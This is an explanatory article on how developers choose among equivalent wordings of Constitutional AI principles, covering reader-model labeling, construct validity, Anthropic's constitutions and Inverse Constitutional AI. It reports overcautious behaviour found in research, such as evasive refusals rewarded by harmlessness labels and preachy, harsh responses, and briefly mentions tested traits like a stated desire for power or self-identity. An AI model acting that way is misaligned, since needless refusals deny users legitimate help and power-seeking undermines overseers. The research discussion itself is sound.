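# Choosing among equivalent wordings of AI training principles without a ground truth

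## What is being chosen, and what a ground truth would be

Constitutional AI, introduced by the AI company Anthropic in 2022, is a method of training AI assistants in which a language model, guided by written instructions, does much of the judging that people would otherwise do. Each instruction is a principle, such as "Choose the response that is less harmful", and a set of principles makes up a constitution. Developers can word any principle in many ways that readers would call equivalent, but a model may apply those wordings differently, so somebody has to pick one. Anthropic's researchers used their own judgment for the first constitutions. Others choose by how well a wording reproduces human preferences, by statistics, test scores or automated search, or by asking people which text they like. All of these methods need something to compare the wordings against, and most principles have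 no obvious standard for that comparison.

### From a principle to a label

A principle affects an assistant through a great many multiple-choice questions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. Developers start with a prompt meant to draw out something harmful and have the assistant generate two responses. People wrote just under a quarter of these prompts, and a language model generated the rest. The prompt and its two responses become a preference pair once they have a label, which marks the better response. A paid annotator supplies the label in ordinary training from human feedback, but in Constitutional AI a second language model does. This reader model, which Bai and colleagues call the feedback model, receives the conversation, one principle, and the responses as options (A) and (B). The developers then read off the probability it gives to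 each option.

Suppose the reader model gives 0.45 to (A) and 0.15 to (B), with the rest spread over other continuations. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.75 and 0.25, and those two numbers are the label. The developers then train a preference model, which assigns a score to any single response, to reproduce the comparisons. Finally they tune the assistant by reinforcement learning, which shifts it toward responses with high scores. Anthropic's original run used 182,831 comparisons of this sort for harmlessness and kept human labels only for helpfulness. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, break the same route into five steps, and the wording of the principle enters at just one of them, the labeling. (Bai and colleagues also use principles in an earlier stage, where a model critiques and rewrites its own drafts. Wording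 matters there too, but labeling is where a developer can compare two wordings pair by pair.)

Few rules are originally written as instructions for choosing between responses. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to build constitutions, gives one rule in three versions. The general rule is "The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data". As a statement about conduct it becomes "The assistant should not disclose any personal information", and as an instruction to a reader model, "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". These versions differ in meaning, although most people would accept all three. The general rule protects the user's data, while the statement covers anybody's, so a response that gives a senator's date of birth breaks only the statement. The instruction can't be used to choose between two responses that both disclose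 something. Under one of Anthropic's principles on the same subject, as worded in *C3AI*, the better response is the one with "the least amount of personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". This principle can be used to rank two such responses, but it doesn't cover the user's own data.

Kyrychenko and colleagues had a language model convert 185 rules, then reviewed the results by hand and judged that 88.5% needed no change, which leaves about 21 that did. They read the two versions of each rule and decided whether they meant the same thing, which is a different check from comparing the labels the two versions produce.

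### Two senses of "equivalent"

Two wordings are equivalent to people if competent readers take them to ask for the same thing, and equivalent in effect if a reader model gives the same labels under both. The evidence so far is that equivalence to people doesn't guarantee equivalence in effect.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) examines instructions that researchers already use when language models grade text. A model wrote four rephrasings of each instruction, and people rated whether the versions set the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. Ten annotators then graded material under the different wordings. Their agreement with one another was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect). Five language models averaged 0.40 across the same kind of rewordings. Repeating an unchanged instruction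 gave 0.89, so randomness in the models explains little of the drop. Labels did not match better when two instructions were more similar in meaning (the correlation was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

The gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks, because Subasic and colleagues rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, which could have shifted the scale. Their tasks were also mostly ratings of dialogue and question answering, which are fairly different from judgments about moral principles. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to the situation in Constitutional AI, because one of its four tasks asks a model to pick the better of two responses. Among models with enough data, the share of identical verdicts under two wordings ran from about 0.77 to 0.996. But a model can also disagree with itself when it gets the same wording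 twice. After Bellibatlu and colleagues subtracted that noise, rewording lowered agreement by 4.5 percentage points on average, which did not meet their threshold for a meaningful effect once they allowed for similarities among models from the same company. For one-to-five ratings of a summary's coherence, the drop was 18 points, which did meet the threshold. Rewording therefore probably has a modest effect on pairwise choices, and much of the alarming instability may be specific to rating scales.

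Even a modest effect of wording leaves a choice to make. Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs and two equivalent wordings of a principle about harm. The reader model gives the same label under both wordings on 940 pairs and different labels on 60. The choice of wording makes no difference on the 940, because any mistake in those labels occurs under both. If the labels had matched on all 1,000, the developer could have picked a wording at random, at least as far as the training data are concerned. (Strictly, the probabilities would have to match too, because a 0.9 and a 0.55 favor the same response but affect the preference model's training differently.) Any reason to prefer one wording for its labels must therefore concern those 60 pairs, and some of those differences may just be noise in the reader model.

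Suppose the developer also has human labels for all 1,000 pairs and selects the wording with the higher agreement, meaning the share of pairs on which the reader model picks the response that people picked. Each pair offers only two options, so exactly one wording matches the human label on every disputed pair. Suppose wording 1 matches on 35 of the 60 disputed pairs and wording 2 on the other 25, and both match on 600 of the remaining 940. Agreement is then 63.5% for wording 1 and 62.5% for wording 2. In general, if *d* of *N* pairs are disputed and wording 1 matches on *a* of them, its lead is (2*a* − *d*)/*N*, which here can't exceed six percentage points. A fair coin tossed 60 times gives a split at least as lopsided as 35 to 25 about a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence for wording 1 even if the human labels are good.

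### What would count as the right label

A ground truth for the 60 pairs would be a correct label for each pair that didn't depend on the wording of the principle, the reader model that applied it, or the annotator. For example, the product of 17 and 24 is 408 however the question is phrased, and a developer can run a sorting program to check whether it returns the list in order. There is no comparable way to check a label when the principle is to choose the less harmful or the wiser response.

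People can supply labels, but a label may record a choice between two defensible answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when its criteria are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle, so that several ratings are correct. Raters may reasonably differ over whether a longer answer is more helpful, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on culture. Annotators usually have to choose a single option, so the dataset doesn't show when someone found both defensible.

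Guerdan and colleagues write the recorded choices for an item as *O* = *F*(*Eθ*). Here *θ* describes the sets of answers that raters would stand by on careful reflection, *E* accounts for their slips of attention, and *F* forces each rater to pick one option. A developer with an ordinary dataset sees only *O*. This affected the choice of judge in an experiment on toxicity with five commercial models as candidates. The usual agreement measures led to a judge that performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues chose by allowing for several correct answers.

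Many preference pairs have an obvious answer, possibly including many of the 940. But equivalent wordings probably lead to different choices mostly on close calls, where a ground truth is hardest to obtain.

Psychologists ran into this problem long ago with tests of anxiety and intelligence, which can't be measured directly the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the capabilities of language models as "constructs" for the same reason. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that testers must investigate it when people accept neither an outside standard nor a given range of test material as a full definition of the quality being measured. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the same idea to AI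 benchmarks. Agreement with a set of labels is easy to compute, but whether it measures "harmlessness" is a question of construct validity.

Cronbach and Meehl give an example of a standard no better than the test it is supposed to check. A psychologist wonders whether counting the dots in a certain figure indicates "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings of patients as the criterion. The psychiatrist was swayed toward "rigid" for one easygoing patient because the man had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. There is no good reason to treat straightening a blotter as a better sign of rigidity than counting dots. They also imagine two users of a test of aggressiveness, one of whom means open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second user that the test works will convince the first that it doesn't. Two developers arguing over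 a wording are in the same position if the word is "harmful" and they disagree over whether an unhelpful refusal does harm.

The same paper also gives a more hopeful example, in which a poor standard led to a better one. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. Thermometers became the better authority because their readings also agreed with melting points and gas pressures, and eventually with a theory of heat. A wording that developers choose for its match to fallible human labels could earn trust in a similar way, but a close match to one set of labels isn't enough. The wording would also have to predict results that don't depend on those labels.

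### How a selection criterion can presuppose its target

The target of a wording is what developers want it to bring about, such as harmless behavior. A selection criterion is the measure or judgment they use to choose between wordings. If someone's answer to "what counts as harmless?" is already built into a criterion, that criterion gives no independent support for a wording.

Labels are the clearest way for that to happen. In work before Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response. A canned "I can't answer that" is harmless, and Bai and colleagues think the instruction likely produced a good deal of data favoring evasion. (Another possible cause they mention is that the workers may have been choosing the more harmful response at each step of the conversation, which looks like the same question inverted.) A developer who selected wordings by agreement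 with those labels would tend to end up with one that rewards evasion, and would see it score well on "harmlessness".

The choice of data or test can determine which wording scores best, even if every label is right. A test made up of dangerous requests rewards refusing, while a test made up of innocent requests that merely sound dangerous rewards answering, so the two can favor different wordings. Sometimes a dataset also rewards an unintended feature. In the human votes behind the preference task in JudgeSense, people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons, so a developer who uses those votes as the standard rewards length.

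The reader model's labels may also reflect dispositions left by its own training. Kundu and colleagues, who tried a constitution that amounted to doing what is best for humanity, warn that so short a text "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". In a small check in C3AI, Kyrychenko and colleagues tested ten principles on 50 examples they had written, each with an intended response. Llama-3-8B picked the intended response 90.0% of the time when given the matching principle, and still did so 77.1% of the time when given a principle meant for a different question. They attribute the second result mostly to principles that also applied to questions written for other principles. That is plausible, but the model may also have leaned toward the better-behaved response whatever the instruction, and a run with no principle would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.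 If dispositions do affect labels that much, a criterion that favors wordings with stable labels may simply favor wordings that have little effect on the model's existing dispositions.

To find out quickly where a criterion gets its direction, one can imagine reversing every label, so that the response marked better becomes the one marked worse, and check whether the procedure would now pick the opposite wording. This label-reversal check was devised for this reference and is not an established test. In the invented example, reversal turns 35 against 25 into 25 against 35, and wording 2 wins with 37.5% agreement to 36.5%, with no sign of a problem in the calculation. Selection by agreement takes its direction entirely from the labels, so it would pick the more harmful wording just as readily if annotators had marked the more harmful responses as better.

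If reversing the labels flips a procedure's choice, the case for the chosen wording can be no stronger than the case for the labels. This is not a defect in itself, since a criterion based on a genuine ground truth would also flip if someone falsified the record. Other procedures, such as C3AI's psychometric selection, give the same result when the labels are reversed. C3AI's selection works from correlations among principles, and the correlation between two columns of ones and zeros stays the same when every one becomes a zero and every zero a one. Such a procedure does not get its direction from the labels, and it cannot tell harmless from harmful by itself. Anything that points it toward the target has to come from somewhere else, such as the pool of principles that people gave it.

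Real annotators are more often biased in one direction than wrong about everything. A natural response is to test the chosen wording on held-out data, which are examples set aside until after the choice is made. This guards against overfitting, which here means choosing a wording that matched the labels by luck. Suppose 100 wordings each match the human labels on 60 hard pairs no better than independent coin tosses would. The luckiest will still match on about 40 of the 60. On 60 fresh pairs it will match on only about 30, and the developer will know not to trust it.

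Fresh pairs don't protect against wrong labels. If annotators marked evasive responses as the harmless ones in the pairs used to choose a wording, the same annotators under the same instructions will have done so in the held-out pairs, and a wording that rewards evasion will do well on both. More pairs from the same source would not have exposed this fault in Anthropic's labels. For the comparison tests in the 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The gap in harmlessness scores between an assistant trained only to be helpful and one also trained to be harmless was much smaller than in the earlier work. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the new instruction, though they had also switched to a different supplier of crowdworkers since the earlier work.

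## Anthropic's early constitutions: wording by judgment and random sampling

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the first wordings themselves, kept what seemed to work, and used several overlapping versions at once. They say they picked their principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way for research purposes". They also say they took less care over the design than the team behind Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue assistant, and they hoped a larger group would eventually redo the work. They thought the principles deserved close study because they contained so little text. Training from human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and for harmlessness the researchers replaced these with 16 short instructions.

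### How the first wordings came about

Many of the 16 principles were near-paraphrases of one another. For each comparison, the developers drew one at random and gave it to the reader model, so they did not have to decide which wording was best. Each wording was used in about 11,400 of the harmlessness comparisons.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the number of principles mattered, though only at the earlier critique-and-rewrite stage. Using more principles made no significant difference to the harmlessness scores of the rewritten drafts. This is only weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the test did not compare one phrasing with another. The scores also came from a preference model trained on human feedback, and the researchers suspected that their human harmlessness data rewarded evasive responses.

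Kundu and colleagues wrote nine statements about the good of humanity for their constitution. They chose the exact text "somewhat arbitrarily" and left optimizing it to later research. One statement favors the response that is "less existentially risky for the human race", and another favors the response that "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer. These are probably not equivalent even to people. A warm answer and a cold answer to a question about grief carry the same existential risk, but someone who loves humanity would presumably prefer the warm one.

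In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained two preference models on the same questions and the same pairs of responses, so that only the principles used to label the responses differed. One set of principles targeted particular traits, such as a stated desire for power, and the other was the set about humanity. The two models did almost equally well on some traits, but on questions about an AI's desire for its own identity, the humanity version picked the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The two sets differ in content, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of rewording. The same design could compare two wordings of one principle, but it would require training a separate preference model for each wording.

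Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2023), a post listing the 58 principles then behind the company's assistant Claude, describes the process of developing them as "trial-and-error". One broad principle worked "remarkably well". It favored the response that is "as harmless and ethical as possible", ruled out toxic or racist responses and support for crime, and ended by asking for something "wise, peaceful, and ethical". When the developers tried "a much longer and more specific principle", it tended to generalize worse. The successful principle, at 44 words, is the longest of the 58, so length alone probably doesn't explain why the others did worse. The post gives no example of a wording that failed and doesn't report how many the developers tried, so it is hard to tell whether the successful wording worked well because of its quality or by chance.

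The developers also noticed that the trained model could be judgmental or annoying, so they added principles that favored a proportionate tone, including one that warns against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive". Bai and colleagues had already tried similar rewriting in 2022, and reported only that it seemed to improve behavior. In both cases, people changed the principles because they disliked something in the model's responses.

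### Rewriting what the public said

A developer who asks other people for values still has to word the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and that the final constitution had 75 principles. Participants wrote general rules ("The AI should not do X"), but the training method used instructions for choosing between two responses, so the researchers "had to do some subjective mapping" from one form to the other.

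For example, they began with these three statements:

- "The AI should not say racist or sexist things"
- "AI should not encourage racism"
- "AI should not discriminate on race or sexual preference"

Anthropic merged these into a single principle. It favors the response that "least encourages racism or sexism", and it uses "or" to list racist or sexist remarks alongside discrimination by race or sexual preference.

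Merging the three public statements into one principle changed their meaning. The statements are prohibitions, which a response either breaks or doesn't, while the merged principle ranks two responses even if both are terrible or both are fine. The merged principle also covers encouraging sexism, while the original statement about encouragement covered only racism. Its "or" doesn't specify whether a mildly sexist joke is worse than a polite argument for discrimination, so that depends on the reader model. None of this looks like bad faith, and most people who voted for the three statements would probably accept the merged text, though they didn't vote on it.

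The researchers considered using a fixed template to instruct the reader model to choose the response most consistent with a given statement, quoted word for word. This would have avoided "too much editorialization". They decided against it because it departed from the style of the constitution they knew worked, though they admitted they didn't know whether the style mattered. Someone would also still have had to choose the template's wording.

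They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. People who tried both found no significant difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, although the public model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The two constitutions differed in their values as well as their phrasing, so these results don't show whether the rewriting was faithful. Comparing the merged principle with the template on the same pairs would have been a more direct check.

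### Pooling wordings instead of choosing one

Drawing wordings at random is one way to pool them, or use several together. Developers can also have the reader model judge every pair under every wording and then average the probabilities. Kundu and colleagues suggested that averaging might give better data but left it to future work because of the computation it would require. With nine statements and 97,706 questions, the reader model would have had to make 879,354 judgments instead of 97,706.

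In the long run the two methods aim at the same label. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the reader model gives to response (A) under wording *i*, and *w*ᵢ the share of draws that go to that wording. The average label is then

*y* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

With random draws, each pair gets only one of the *p*ᵢ as its label. If the preference model predicts probability *q* for (A) and the label is *y*, its training penalty is −[*y* log *q* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*)]. This penalty is linear in *y*, so its average over many random draws equals the penalty for the average label. Random drawing therefore approximates averaging, with less computation but more noise.

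Pooling is attractive because a strange reading of one wording affects only a fraction of the labels. Bai and colleagues found that the preference model's behavior was "notably more robust" with 16 wordings than with one, although they describe this as a qualitative impression and give no figure.

It also has a weakness, which shows up with a single pair. Suppose a user asks about mixing two cleaning products. Response (A) explains the danger and response (B) refuses to discuss it. The reader model gives (A) these probabilities under three invented wordings:

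| Wording | Probability for (A) |
|---|---|
| "Choose the response that is less harmful" | 0.70 |
| "Choose the response that would do less harm" | 0.60 |
| "Choose the more harmless response" | 0.25 |

The average is about 0.52, so (A) wins narrowly. Suppose somebody adds "Choose the response that is more harmless", which is the third wording in a different order, and the reader model again gives (A) 0.25. The average falls to 0.45 and (B) wins. (If each wording cast a whole vote, the result would go from two to one for (A) to a tie.) The added wording counts one reading of "harmless" twice without adding any information about cleaning products.

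Even with pooling, developers still choose which wordings enter the pool and how often each one is drawn. Anthropic's 2023 list has four principles about causing offense outside the West, which refer to "a non-western audience", a non-Western cultural tradition, people with a non-Western education, and people from a less industrialized or less rich culture. If all 58 principles are equally likely to be drawn, about 7% of draws will address this concern, while under 2% will use the single principle about medical advice. Perhaps Anthropic wanted that ratio, but it gives no reason for it in the post.

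Anthropic faced this problem with the public constitution and removed duplicate statements, partly to avoid "arbitrarily upweighting particular ideas". Polis, the voting platform, shows each participant only some of the statements, so two people might propose the same rule without having seen each other's. But when many people independently submit the same idea, many people may care about it, and keeping the duplicates might have represented the majority better. The researchers weren't sure they had made the right trade-off.

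Some overlap remained. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) has separate principles favoring the response that is "as truthful as possible", the one "most grounded in facts" and the one that "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion". Only one principle mentions people with disabilities. Kyrychenko and colleagues later used correlations between principles to prune Anthropic's list, which at least gives a rule for what counts as a duplicate.

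A random draw can also match a principle with an irrelevant pair of responses. The researchers trained on the public constitution with the same prompts they used for Anthropic's own, and later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. For example, if the reader model has to pick which of two responses about shoplifting is more accessible to people with disabilities, its label is probably either noise or a general preference for the nicer answer.

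Pooling also cannot cancel an error that all the wordings share. Bai and colleagues had 16 wordings in the pool when they found that too much training made their models harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or prone to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". More paraphrases by the same people for the same reader model would probably not have helped much, but adding a new consideration (don't overreact) seemed to help.

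### The case for the designers' judgment

Philosophers have defended a method close to the one these researchers used. Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that people justify rules of inference by checking them against inferences they accept, and justify inferences by checking them against the rules. If a rule and an inference conflict, people can revise either one. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called it reflective equilibrium when someone's principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together after they have adjusted both.

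Suppose a designer starts with "Choose the response that is less harmful". When someone asks how to shoplift, the reader model picks a long lecture over a brief refusal. The designer thinks the lecture is worse, so she adds a clause against preachiness. Then, for a user who has had a bad day, the reader model uses the new text and picks a plain answer over an effusive one. At first she thinks this is wrong. She could add an exception, or she could decide on reflection that the effusive answer was a bit patronizing, change her verdict, and leave the text alone.

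Choosing a wording by judgment has an advantage over fitting it to a fixed set of labels, because a designer can notice a fault that nobody thought to label. A designer can also reject a standard that turns out to be bad, as Bai and colleagues did when they revised their instructions to crowdworkers to discourage evasive answers. Every alternative also depends on somebody's judgment at some point, if only about which annotators to hire or which test to use.

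An obvious objection is that the designers are judging the results by their own standard. If "harmless" means whatever the researchers find harmless, then a text they have adjusted until they like the results will look good whatever they believe. The numerical tests don't entirely avoid this problem. In one, Bai and colleagues used 438 comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked, including some new ones in which an evasive response loses to a harmless and helpful one. A good score on that test means that the labels match the views of people at the company that wrote the principles.

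The label-reversal check gives a slightly better result here than for selection by agreement, where reversing the labels reverses the result. If all of a designer's verdicts on cases were reversed, they would conflict with her general convictions, such as that poisoning people is bad, and she might realize that something had gone wrong. But this protection comes from other beliefs she already holds, so a second designer who starts from different convictions could reach an equally stable equilibrium around a different text.

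How much this matters depends on what the wording is for. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its selection of principles "reflects our own choices as designers". If the aim is an assistant that behaves as its developers intend, their considered judgments are the right standard, and they can check the reader model's labels to see whether it applies the text as they intend. If the aim is harmlessness in a sense that outsiders could dispute, the designers' satisfaction is only weak evidence. Rawls wanted people to set aside judgments made when they stood to gain from the answer. A company that sells an assistant gains if the assistant is pleasant to use, so outsiders should check the company's judgment that preachy answers are bad, even though it is very likely correct.

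Kundu and colleagues provide a little outside evidence. They tested their preference models on 500 comparisons for which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the more harmless response. The models trained with the nine arbitrary statements did better than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, so rough wording by judgment seems good enough for clear cases. But requiring four people to agree removes most of the close cases, where the choice of wording matters most.

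The published accounts also describe mostly one half of reflective equilibrium, in which the developers disliked an output and changed a principle. The revised instruction about evasiveness comes closest to the other half, but neither the 2022 paper nor the 2023 post reports a case in which a principle persuaded the researchers that their first judgment of a response was wrong. Such cases may have occurred and gone unreported.

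### What Anthropic discloses in 2026

Anthropic has since given up the list of standalone principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, a document of more than 80 pages, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the company's intentions for Claude and explain the reasons behind its guidance. They worry that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader than intended. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. They present this view about wording as their "present understanding".

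Wording still influences labels under the new approach. Anthropic explained when it announced the document in January 2026 that Claude uses the text to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. The text therefore has to be "a useful artifact for training" as well as a statement of ideals. This suggests that training results influence the phrasing, but Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it compares alternative wordings or what measure it would use to choose between them.

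It disclosed more about the drafting. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and led several rounds of revision. Outside experts commented, and several Claude models gave feedback and in many cases wrote first drafts. The wording was still chosen by judgment, with more people and some models involved. OpenAI likewise lists feedback forms, expert input and listening sessions among its sources of views on how its models should behave. Such views can help decide what a text should aim for, but they don't show how a model will apply two different phrasings of it.

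Joe Carlsmith (2026), a lead author of the new constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking only for himself, that having a constitution lets developers experiment: "if I word the constitution like this, see what happens". He did not describe the results of any such experiment. He called the decision process "pretty informal" and said that Anthropic was making choices quickly on "scanty, underdeveloped, often non-public evidence", which he considered unacceptable given the stakes. Some of Anthropic's training techniques are proprietary, so outsiders could not reproduce a comparison of wordings even if they had both texts.

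Carlsmith also pointed out that "ethical" in the constitution means, in a sense, whatever Claude takes it to mean when producing training data. The developers therefore have good reason to show Claude drafts, since its comments may reveal that it reads a sentence differently from how they meant it. But Claude's approval is a poor reason to prefer a wording, because it may approve of a sentence that fits dispositions it already has, including any the developers were hoping to change.

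Askell and colleagues also use the term "reflective equilibrium", but for Claude's attitude rather than their own drafting method. They hope that Claude will examine the values in the document and find that it endorses them, and they want to know if it doesn't. They would learn much more from disagreement than from agreement, because disagreement would have arisen despite training on the text, while training on a different wording might have produced agreement just as well.

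## Inverse Constitutional AI: choosing by agreement with human preferences

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the designers' taste can use other people's choices instead. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) turns this idea into a complete procedure. Inverse Constitutional AI, or ICAI, reverses Constitutional AI, which uses principles to produce labels, by starting from existing labels and searching for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to reproduce them. Findeis and colleagues mainly wanted to learn what preference datasets contain, including unintended biases. But they also propose using the resulting constitutions to label new data, and anyone who does that is choosing wordings by their agreement with human preferences.

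### The objective and the five steps

Let *p*ₒ be the original labels on a set of preference pairs, and let *p*ₘ(*c*) be the labels that a reader model *M* gives to the same pairs when its prompt contains the constitution *c*. ICAI tries to solve this problem:

maximize agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)) subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*

Here |*c*| is the number of principles in the constitution and *n* is an upper limit, usually three or five in the experiments. The limit keeps the list readable and reduces overfitting to quirks of individual pairs. The formula has no term for harmlessness or any other quality, so any preference for these qualities has to come from the labels. It also depends on the reader model, so the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

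No program can search through every possible text, so the algorithm approximates the answer in five steps. In step 1, a language model is given one pair with its label and proposes rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. This is done with two prompts for each pair. One asks for likely rules, and the other tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses and asks for rules that select some bad trait. Findeis and colleagues added the second prompt because a single prompt rarely produced both flattering and unflattering explanations.

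Many of the proposed rules are near-duplicates. In step 2, the algorithm converts each rule to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar rules into clusters. In step 3, it keeps one random rule from each cluster. In step 4, the reader model applies each remaining rule to the pairs and answers "A", "B" or "None" (if the rule is irrelevant). In step 5, the algorithm removes rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or produce more incorrect answers than correct ones. It ranks the others by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top *n*.

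Step 3 chooses among equivalent wordings at random. If a cluster contains "Select the more polite response", "Select the response with a politer tone" and "Select the response that avoids rudeness", the algorithm keeps one and never scores the other two. Agreement with human labels therefore affects whether politeness is chosen over, say, brevity, but not how politeness is worded. The randomly chosen rule can also misrepresent the whole cluster. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), which proposes improvements to ICAI, gives the example of a rule favoring responses that engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Step 3 can keep such a rule and discard a better one.

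A developer could compare the paraphrases by skipping the clustering and testing every rule. Findeis and colleagues tried this on four datasets, for a different reason. Average agreement rose from 66.4% to 70.0% on one dataset, fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on another, and changed by less than two points on the other two, with large variation between runs. They suspect the gain came from repetition, because including several versions of one rule in the same prompt may make a model more likely to follow it. The gain could also have come from selecting better wordings, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

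### Known rules, human choices and reversed labels

Findeis and colleagues first tested ICAI on artificial data with known rules. Each dataset had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The rules in the "orthogonal" set were neutral preferences, such as cats over dogs. The "aligned" set favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the "unaligned" set reversed those labels. The researchers tested each constitution on the same pairs used to generate it, so these results show only that the method can work.

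They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. The majority choice became the label, with ties broken at random. In each of six runs, the researchers used ICAI to generate a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. They also repeated the experiment with every label reversed, and ran a larger reversed version that used 324 pairs to generate the constitution and 324 to test it. The table compares each constitution with a default annotator, which is the same model choosing the better response without a constitution.

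| Labels | Reader model | Default annotator | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, orthogonal | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Artificial, aligned | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| Artificial, unaligned | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |
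| AlpacaEval, reversed, larger | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed, larger | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.8% | 54.2% |

On the original AlpacaEval labels, the constitutions made little difference. GPT-4o agreed with the labels slightly less often with a constitution than without one, and GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly more often. Both models had probably learned similar preferences in training, so a constitution could add little. Findeis and colleagues accept that agreement is most useful for judging constitutions that go against a model's existing preferences or cover things it has no preference about. Agreement is therefore less useful for choosing a wording about harmlessness, because a modern assistant will usually have strong dispositions there already.

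The reversed runs serve as a label-reversal check. With the labels reversed, GPT-4o wrote constitutions that favor a response that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic" or "lacks depth in analysis". Following them, it matched two thirds of the reversed labels, compared with 68.5% of the originals. A developer could not tell from those two scores alone which constitution came from the reversed labels. Without steps 4 and 5, agreement on the reversed AlpacaEval labels was only 40.8%, so testing candidates against the labels largely determines which preferences the constitution favors.

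The method doesn't always follow the labels, though. In the smaller reversed run, GPT-3.5-Turbo used the same constitutions from GPT-4o and matched only 39.5% of the labels. It agreed with the original human choices on the other 60.5%, so its existing dispositions outweighed the instructions to select flawed responses. Two models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family fell in between, with just under 60% agreement when they used one of GPT-4o's constitutions. These were all 2024 models, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Newer models may be more or less likely to follow a constitution that conflicts with their dispositions, and these results don't show which.

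### A high score for a wording few would endorse

Findeis and colleagues also looked for unintended biases in real labels. They generated 400 candidate principles and tested them on 1,000 pairs. Half of the pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, and half from PRISM, a study of conversations on values and controversial subjects. They then retested the principles that looked like biases on more than 13,000 pairs, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader model. In the table, the first figure is agreement with the human labels on pairs where the model marked the principle as relevant. The figure in brackets is the share of pairs it marked that way. Each principle begins with "Select the response that".

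| Dataset | "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" | "is more concise and structured" | "contains redundant information" | "provides a numbered list format" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57.1% (97.1%) | 42.9% (95.5%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 62.3% (45.5%) |
| PRISM | 57.7% (96.9%) | 42.7% (94.6%) | 35.1% (3.0%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| AlpacaEval | 52.2% (80.4%) | 47.4% (98.6%) | 44.7% (7.3%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |

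Hardly anyone would put the first wording in a constitution, because "overly" makes it an instruction to choose a response that is longer than it should be. Yet it agrees with 57.1% of about 4,970 relevant labels from Chatbot Arena. That is about ten standard deviations above chance, since the standard deviation for that many coin tosses is 0.7 percentage points.

ICAI's ranking rule makes the "overly lengthy" principle look even better. The rule scores a principle by its correct answers minus its incorrect ones. This equals *Nr*(2*a* − 1) if the principle is relevant to a share *r* of *N* pairs and agrees with the labels on a share *a* of those. On Chatbot Arena, the "overly lengthy" principle scores about +705 and the numbered-list principle about +570, so this rule alone would prefer the principle that demands excessive length, although the list principle is right more often when it applies.

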